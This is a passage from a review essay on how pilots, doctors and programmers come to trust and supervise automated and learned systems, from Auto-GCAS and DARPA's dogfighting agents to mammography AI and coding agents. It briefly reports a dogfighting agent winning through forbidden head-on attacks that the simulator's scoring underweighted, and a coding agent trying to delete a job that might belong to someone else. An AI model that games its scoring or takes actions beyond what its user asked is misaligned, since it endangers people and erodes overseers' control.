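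In the first year of interviews, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found that pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, influenced their trust. They remained somewhat sceptical and tended to blame faults on hardware. This protects trust in the software's logic, which is reasonable if the hardware is at fault, but it could also hide a weakness in that logic. To the researchers' surprise, pilots also said that activations did not harm reputations. The interviews again suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots flew.

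Many more pilots heard about saves than experienced an activation. The Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with its first save, over Syria, in February 2015. The best-known save involved a foreign student pilot, call sign "Ocho", who was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. He lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and he added to the pull as he regained consciousness. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he says he thought he was waking up in bed, while his instructor was screaming at him to recover. Thuloweit reported in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that he later met the test pilots and engineers at Edwards Air Force Base.

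A recording of a save like this lets pilots see when the system acts, what it does and why they might need it, but it doesn't show which crashes the system would fail to prevent. Other researchers who interviewed pilots about a related system for avoiding mid-air collisions noticed that a video of one successful test raised trust almost at once. They recommended also showing videos of failures, because pilots who see only successes may trust a system too much.

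Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, and Lockheed Martin's describes an installation due in June 2019 as a future event, so the total in late 2026 may be higher. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. That figure is the share of past accidents the design could have prevented, so it is weaker evidence than a count of successes and failures in service would be.

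The saves have helped the technology spread. The Air Force began fitting it to the F-35 in 2019. The U.S. Air Force (2026) reports in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* that it is expanding and upgrading the F-16 version. The Navy will install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

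### The learned pilot of Air Combat Evolution

Auto-GCAS performs only one manoeuvre, for one purpose. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, wanted a machine that could choose its own manoeuvres against an opponent. Its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, used close-range dogfighting as the test. The larger aim was to let pilots leave the flying to the machine and concentrate on directing a battle.

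The programme's developers trained software agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In a typical set-up, an agent receives the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft and sends stick and throttle commands many times a second. It gains points for getting behind the opponent and hitting it, and loses points for being hit or flying into the ground. Its first commands are close to random. After each batch of fights, the training program adjusts the agent's neural network to make the commands that led to high scores more likely.

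In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in a simulator. The agent had perfect information about its opponent's position. It also made head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid in real aircraft because of the risk of collision. It had learned to win under the simulator's scoring, which gave that risk less weight than a pilot would.

Real flights therefore needed further protection. The programme used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent with a switch, and the X-62A's own programmed computers could also return control to them if the aircraft exceeded set limits. The agents had to follow the rules that human pilots follow in training, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. Testers began with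 defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to attacks.

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A simple programmed monitor, which they can test thoroughly, limits a more capable controller whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Auto-GCAS applies the same idea to a human pilot. The monitor only has to check whether the aircraft can still recover, not why the controller made a mistake. Run-time assurance works well for dangers that engineers can define precisely, such as hitting the ground, but it cannot detect that the agent has chosen a foolish tactic or the wrong opponent.

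In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force announced the fights in April 2024 but did not say who won. By then the project had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that in early 2026 test pilots used AI aboard an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile.

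MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, counts more than 60 test flights by early 2026 and says the safety pilots never had to use the switch. That is encouraging, but even 60 independent trials of one system without an intervention would be compatible with a true intervention rate of about one in 20 flights. The software kept changing, so these flights were not trials of one system. The safety pilots were also watching the agent closely, which a pilot in combat could not do.

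### Measuring trust from gaze and actions

DARPA wanted to know whether pilots would let an agent fly while they did something else. A pilot may say that she trusts the agent and still keep checking on it, so the programme studied what pilots did and how their bodies reacted.

The University of Iowa fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors to study how pilots react to an AI's decisions. In early tests, which DARPA described in 2021, the evaluation pilot sat in the back and managed a simulated battle on a display while the aircraft manoeuvred. It looked to her as if an AI was flying, but a safety pilot in front was carrying out the AI's commands by hand. This let the researchers run the tests before anyone connected the AI to the controls.

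The researchers compared how often the pilot looked outside to check on the aircraft with how long she spent on the battle display. They could also record whether and when she took back control. A pilot who trusts the agent should check and intervene less. A major advantage of this measure is that it is continuous and does not interrupt the pilot with questions.

Gaze shows monitoring, though, which is a behaviour, and Lee and See distinguish behaviour from trust. A pilot may look at the battle display because she trusts the agent, because the battle has become too demanding, or because she has forgotten to check the agent. Physiological signals are also ambiguous, since a fast heartbeat may come from distrust or from a 5 g turn.

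The measure is more useful when researchers also vary how well the agent flies. Suppose one pilot spends 20 per cent of her time checking the agent, whether it is flying well or badly. Another spends 10 per cent when it flies well and 30 per cent when it flies badly. If it flies well half the time, both average 20 per cent, but only the second is adjusting to how well the agent flies. Researchers also need to count takeovers separately for good and bad flying, much as uptake and resistance separate good advice from bad. DARPA's 2021 announcement described the sensors but gave no results of this kind.

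Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and afterwards said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. By flying, he showed confidence in the aircraft's safety arrangements, but a flight of about an hour against a known, friendly opponent does not test whether the AI would choose targets well.

### One unreliable drone among four

The next step is for a pilot to direct several aircraft from outside them. After the first Auto-GCAS interviews and before the first such aircraft, researchers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots what would most hinder their trust in an "autonomous wingman". Both groups worried about extra workload and the absence of a human decision-maker. F-16 pilots also mentioned reliability, and F-22 pilots doubted that the machine could adapt to new circumstances. The pilots had only a written description to go on,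 so their answers were expectations that later researchers could test.

One fear was that a single faulty drone would lower a pilot's trust in all of them, which is an example of what psychologists call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force experiment with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios and monitored four drones at a time. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots had to report odd behaviour and choose a drone to strike a ground target.

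The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but it did increase the pilots' workload, as the interviewed pilots had feared. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different abilities made no clear difference. Joseph Lyons, who led the study and had worked on the Auto-GCAS research, told Dolan that the experiment needed repeating because the sample was small. With 13 pilots, it could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. The pilots' task also included looking for errors, which probably made it easier to judge each drone separately than it would be in combat.

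Even if the result holds, judging each drone separately is not always right. If one drone has a damaged sensor, the pilot should keep trusting the other three. But if all four run the same learned software and one misreads an unfamiliar decoy, the others will probably misread it too. The pilot should then trust all four less, at least near decoys, and the pull-down effect would be good judgement. A useful display would help her distinguish a fault in one drone from a weakness they all share. The published account does not describe a test of this distinction, and pilots would have to learn it in training.

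### Preparing pilots for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force calls its uncrewed fighters Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) describes planned teams in which one pilot directs several autonomous aircraft on missions that once needed more pilots. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October.

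A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California on 6 April 2026, without injuring anyone. Investigators traced the accident to an autopilot error involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The crash therefore provides little evidence about learned combat tactics, but it shows that the conventional software underneath can fail too. A safety monitor with a wrong model of the aircraft would miscalculate whether the aircraft could still recover.

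The Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in June 2025 to prepare for the new aircraft. Its members work on tactics and on how squadrons would use CCA, and much of their early work uses simulation. Simulators let pilots practise with more drones than the Air Force owns and try tactics that would be dangerous in the air. In a live demonstration by companies in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an older drone, the MQ-20.

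Such trials can show that the controls work and that a pilot can give an order in flight. They are weaker evidence about whether the pilot will notice a bad decision while fighting. False alarms also add up across a formation. If each drone raises one every 100 minutes, a pilot with four drones gets one about every 25 minutes, in addition to the real alarms. Auto-GCAS avoided this burden by acting very rarely and without the pilot, but a pilot who directs drones has to stay involved.

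Practising with drones in a simulator may also give pilots a slightly wrong idea of how learned software behaves in the air. The X-62A's agents behaved somewhat differently in flight than in the simulator, as their testers had expected. Pilots' experience could also go out of date, because the Air Force wants to be able to change a CCA's mission software without replacing the aircraft.

The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires training and doctrine that let operators understand a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. It also calls for new testing when a system changes, including through machine learning. It does not set a score that pilots must reach, such as how many of a drone's errors they should catch, so the Air Force still has to decide what counts as understanding.

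Officials say that pilots must trust CCA and that working with them in simulators and exercises will build that trust. This is plausible, since experience raised pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS. But Auto-GCAS performs a single manoeuvre with a published purpose and a fixed trigger, and most of the operational pilots had never felt it activate. A pilot directing CCA will have to judge many different decisions, including some that look wrong but are right.

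The Air Force could measure that judgement in the simulators it already uses. Instructors could mix bad decisions with good but surprising ones, record when pilots step in, and repeat the exercise after each software update. The 13-pilot study is a start, but it measured trust and workload over a few scenarios and does not show how well pilots would judge when to step in during a long fight.

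## Doctors with image-reading AI and surgical robots

Medicine has much more evidence than the Air Force about how experts work with machine-learning systems, because hospitals can compare large groups of patients and find out later who was ill. Studies of breast screening show how well specialists judge a machine's advice. Colonoscopy has become the main test of whether doctors keep their own skill while using AI, and robotic surgery shows what can happen to beginners when a machine makes their help unnecessary.

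### Computer-aided detection before deep learning

In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from women without symptoms and find cancer in about five of every 1,000. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

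The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms in 1998. The software looked for patterns that its engineers had chosen, such as clusters of bright specks and star-shaped masses. It used a statistical classifier trained on examples to select which patterns to mark on the image. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first and check the marks afterwards.

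Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread quickly in the United States, but the results were disappointing. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted it. At those seven, radiologists recalled more healthy women and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the rate of cancers found hardly changed. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on more than 600,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists, who found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Among the 107 who worked both ways, sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 83 per cent with CAD and 90 per cent without. Because women were not randomly assigned to CAD, that gap may partly reflect differences between clinics. Still, two studies of this size make a substantial benefit unlikely.

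False alarms are a likely reason. If the software puts two marks on a typical examination, a radiologist who reads 1,000 examinations sees about 2,000 marks, and only about five of the women have cancer. She has to dismiss nearly all the marks and will probably dismiss some correct ones too. The designers of Auto-GCAS faced the same problem and solved it by making the system act very rarely.

Newer systems use deep neural networks, which learn what to look for from large collections of mammograms. They can mark suspicious spots, as the old software did, and they also give the whole examination a risk score. A clinic can use that score to sort examinations before anyone looks at them.

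### The MASAI trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this kind of sorting. The software rated each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

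Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to ordinary reading by two radiologists without AI. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines their results with the earlier detection figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning by Sánchez (2026).

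| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, mostly as a direct result of the sorting rule. If about a tenth of examinations score 10, each examination needs an average of 1.1 readings instead of two, which is 45 per cent fewer.

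The trial mainly tested whether women in the AI group would have more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the arrangement narrowly passed. The news site ecancer overstated the result when it reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

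The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed in the following two years if screening had missed them. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have harmed the woman. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show how many were of each kind. It also tested only one AI system in one country. Even so, it provides far better evidence for a learned system than anyone had for the older CAD.

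### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

A screening programme can get good results even if its radiologists don't know when to believe the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists could tell when to believe it. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

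| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the last group had more than 15 years' experience on average. They resisted bad advice better than the others but still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. When the AI suggested too high a rating, the inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

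These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped the readers. The readings also had no consequences for a patient, and the supposed AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use. The error rate strongly affects overall accuracy. With 12 errors in 40, the very experienced readers got about 71 per cent right overall and the inexperienced about 62 per cent. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong three times in 100, they would have got about 81 and 78 per cent. The inexperienced readers would then score almost as well as the very experienced ones, although they would still rarely catch the system's errors.

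An AI's failure to flag a cancer may matter as much as a false alert. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they spent less time looking at these cases when they used AI. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike Dratsch's study, it included readings without AI for comparison.

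Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The wrong advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction against their own evidence

Radiologists can also give an AI system too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past cases and estimated the probability of each possible finding, with or without the AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared these estimates with the pooled opinion of five specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

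The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their answers moved towards the AI's predictions, improving when those predictions were very confident and getting worse when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' answers.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with one's own judgement. A doctor who made only this mistake would still benefit from the advice, but less than they could. The second is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it is based on the same image the doctor has read.

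Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having fluid around the lung before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 70 per cent, and so does the AI. If the two had independent evidence, the radiologist should square the odds of 7 to 3, which gives a probability of about 84 per cent. But if both are responding to the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds no new information, and she should stay at 70. A radiologist who counts the same evidence twice can end up with a less accurate estimate than if she had never seen the prediction.

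This result can be true alongside Dratsch's, where radiologists followed the supposed AI too readily, because a radiologist who gives good advice half the weight it deserves still moves in the wrong direction whenever the advice is wrong. The studies also differed in that Dratsch's readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had to choose a category, while Agarwal's gave probabilities on a different kind of image. Neither study shows that doctors in general trust AI too much or too little.

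Some radiologists gain more from AI than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 people and measured their calibration, or how closely each one's average confidence without AI matched their accuracy. With AI, the whole group's accuracy rose only from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more, an extra gain roughly equal to the average gain. Martin did not measure how well the radiologists judged the AI. That skill plausibly goes with judging oneself well, because someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong knows when to listen to the AI. But the association between calibration and gain is modest, and with a more detailed measure of calibration it could be due to chance.

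Agarwal's group concludes that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Better training could change this, because if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would give many more of them the AI's prediction. The group tested a model from 2019, so a current one would probably handle a larger share of cases alone.

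### Why MASAI could succeed with fallible readers

In MASAI, the score determined who looked at what, so dividing the work did not require radiologists to decide how much to trust the software. A rough calculation shows how this can produce a good result even if the readers become worse at catching the AI's errors.

*Performance across different versions* reports that 87 per cent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and 45 per cent of interval cancers, scored 10 on the version of the software used in MASAI. In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, two readers without AI would find 75, which is close to the rate in MASAI's control group. At those rates, about 76 of the 100 would score 10. The figures in the last column are invented to show what might happen when AI directs the reading.

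| AI score | Cancers | Found by two readers without AI | Found with AI (assumed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 76 | 65 | 74 |
| 1 to 9 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** | **80** |

With AI, the readers find six of the 24 cancers that the software rated low, down from ten. Those examinations get one fewer reader, and a low score may make the remaining reader less careful, as in the eye-tracking study. But two readers who can see the software's marks find nine more of the other 76 cancers. Overall, the programme finds five more of the 100 cancers, about the same margin as in MASAI. This overall result doesn't show that the women whose cancers the software rates low are worse off.

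Individual radiologists have very little chance of learning from experience where the software fails. At MASAI's rate of interval cancers, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would miss about eight cancers that surface later, and she might hear of them up to two years afterwards, or never. The players in Bansal's game, by contrast, found out at once. The screening programme can collect the missed cancers from all its readers and look for what they have in common.

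The programme also has to watch for software updates. The same study found that a newer version gives 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, up from 87 per cent, but does no better on interval cancers. The update changes which women get a second reader. MASAI's results strictly apply only to the older version.

Other programmes have kept the radiologists' judgement separate from the machine's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as a third reader did better than ordinary double reading. Because the radiologists do not see the score when they first read a mammogram, they cannot defer to it before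 the meeting. However, the arrangement does not reduce the number of first readings, which is what a programme short of radiologists most needs to do.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems that draw a box around suspected growths on the live video raised this rate by about eight percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

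Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial in which the appointment date determined whether it was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the change, when doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

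| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, a relative drop of about a fifth. The rate fell for most of the doctors and rose for only four. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' sex and whether they were over 60. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically unchanged.

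Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the boxes and paid less attention without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was on. Casner's group suspected a similar problem in airline pilots who let their minds wander while the computer navigated. It seems unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma after three months, since they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

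The study was observational, though, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study's second period. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Busier doctors may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, which can happen when an unusually good period ends.

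The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because the detection rate with AI on was still three points below the level that the same centres had reached without any AI. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI's boxes made up for only half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and suggest that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them did worse than usual on days without it. But detection would also have fallen both with and without AI if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed, and these data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

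### Replies and later colonoscopy studies

The journal printed several letters about the study. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They saw no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. They recommended regular practice with AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for properly designed trials.

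Two later studies did not find the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The paper measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards, so the AI neither helped them nor left them worse at finding polyps.

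The Norwegian result is consistent with a modest loss, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The comparison is inconclusive because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might become less attentive while they use AI regularly and recover when they stop. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

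A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish situation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. However, growing experience over the three years could have hidden a small loss of skill from relying on AI, and the study had no group of doctors who never used it.

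Sánchez's October 2026 review names the Polish study as the only direct evidence on loss of skill, but it overlooks both of these studies. Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists. Their attention could still lapse slightly on days without AI. Testing this would require assigning some doctors to use AI regularly and others not to use it, then comparing how both groups perform without it.

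### Trainee surgeons and the robot

Beginners who work with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. The Norwegian study included seven endoscopists who had each done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent while the AI was on, and was 36.3 per cent after it was removed. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between the endoscopists, almost none of the gain remained after removal, so the AI did not clearly teach them to find polyps without it. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

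These beginners at least held the instrument themselves. The management researcher Matthew Beane described a harder case in *Shadow Learning* (2019), based on two years of observing surgery at five hospitals and on interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs someone to hold tissue aside, clear blood and tie stitches. A trainee learns by doing this work, and takes on more of the operation as she improves. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon controls the camera and all the instruments from a console, while the trainee may change instruments at the patient's side or watch from a second console. The surgeon no longer needs her to operate, and letting her do so makes the operation slower and riskier. The surgeon can also take back control instantly. Many trainees got very little time at the controls and qualified to use the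 robot without becoming good at it.

A minority did become competent, and Beane found that they had relied on three practices outside the approved way of learning:

- **Specialising early.** They sought out robotic work in medical school or at the start of their training, at the expense of the general surgical education they were supposed to get.
- **Rehearsing away from patients.** They spent many hours on simulators and watching recorded operations, although the profession valued practice in real surgery.
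- **Struggling with little supervision.** They found occasions to operate near the limit of their ability with no expert watching closely, which rules and custom discouraged.

Senior surgeons then gave more console time to the trainees who already handled it well, so early advantages grew. Hospitals neither banned nor organised these practices. The result, which worried Beane, was a small number of narrowly specialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand. His method was well suited to finding out how people learned, but it does not measure how much worse the other trainees operated or whether patients suffered.

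The robots in Beane's study were not learned systems. They translated the surgeon's hand movements into steadier instrument movements and made no decisions. His fieldwork therefore provides no evidence about blind spots, updates or calibrated trust, but the effect on staffing does carry over. The robot let one expert work without a helper, and trainees had learned by helping. In human-systems integration terms, a reduction in manpower caused a loss of training that nobody had planned for.

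A learned system can have the same effect. Under MASAI's rule, about nine in ten examinations no longer need a second reader. If junior radiologists learn by reading alongside senior ones and discussing the cases where they differ, they will have fewer chances to do so. This is easier to remedy than in surgery, because trainees can read thousands of old mammograms with known outcomes, without AI and without risk to anyone, though somebody still has to set aside the time. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov proposed regular sessions without AI for trainee endoscopists and formal tests of their competence.

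### Training doctors to use language models

Image-reading systems answer a narrow question, and when one draws a box around part of an image, a doctor can check the answer by looking inside the box. A language model proposes a whole diagnosis with reasons. Checking that diagnosis takes much the same thinking as making it, so doctors may need more preparation to use a language model well.

In the first randomised trial, in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 American doctors to work through written cases, either with their usual reference sources or with GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports median scores of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first idea, but the trial did not test either explanation. In a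 second trial, published in 2025, Goh's group gave 92 doctors cases about what to do next for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than those without, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave about 60 doctors a 20-hour course on using AI. Afterwards, those with access to GPT-4o scored about 71 per cent on diagnostic cases, against about 43 per cent for those with conventional resources only. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors. It did not test whether the training explains the difference between this result and Goh's first one. The comparison group's low score also left far more room for improvement than Goh's American doctors had.

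Qazi's group also tested whether doctors with the same kind of training would notice bad advice. They randomly assigned 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course to receive either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. Those given the faulty suggestions scored about 73 per cent, and the others about 85 per cent. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the result shows that the training did not fully protect them. It does not show whether the training helped, because untrained doctors might have done even worse.

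A better trial would assign doctors at random to a course or to none, and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. It should measure how often doctors accept right advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice, because a higher average score could just mean that the course had made them more willing to accept suggestions.

All of these trials used models that are now obsolete. Current models make fewer mistakes on such cases, so doctors get less practice in noticing them. A course can provide that practice by planting errors and telling doctors afterwards which ones they missed, as Hawley's group wanted instructors to do with Patriot crews. It should probably also teach doctors to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because those who received wrong advice attributed to a human expert did no better than those who thought it came from a machine.

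## Programmers supervising coding agents

Programmers took up language models earlier than doctors did, and they now let the models act as well as advise. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change files and run commands. The user sets the task and oversees the work, an arrangement called supervisory control. More skilled people are probably now learning to supervise a learned system in software than in any other field. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people with one product, Claude Code. The product's users spend an average of 20 hours a week on it. Users need no licence, and most of them presumably learn on real work.

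### A coding agent from the user's side

Suppose a programmer maintains a ferry company's website and wants passengers to be able to cancel bookings. She types the request in ordinary English. The agent searches the project for the files that handle bookings and proposes a plan with a cancel button and an automatic refund. She corrects the plan, because the company gives no refunds on the day of departure. The agent then edits the files and runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. When it finishes, it reports what it did.

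Until August 2026, Claude Code also asked for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where nothing happens without approval. Users could allow certain commands in advance or turn off all prompts. Without prompts, the agent works at about level 7, acting first and reporting afterwards, though a user who is watching can still interrupt it.

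Some of the agent's mistakes are ordinary bugs, and others come from doing more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples of the second kind, adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, although that job might have belonged to somebody else. Such an action is hard to spot because it looks like a sensible next step.

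### From writing to directing and reviewing

Anthropic's programmers rely on coding agents more than most. Before Claude Code's launch in February 2025, the company's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its code. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of all contributions in September. Each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third.

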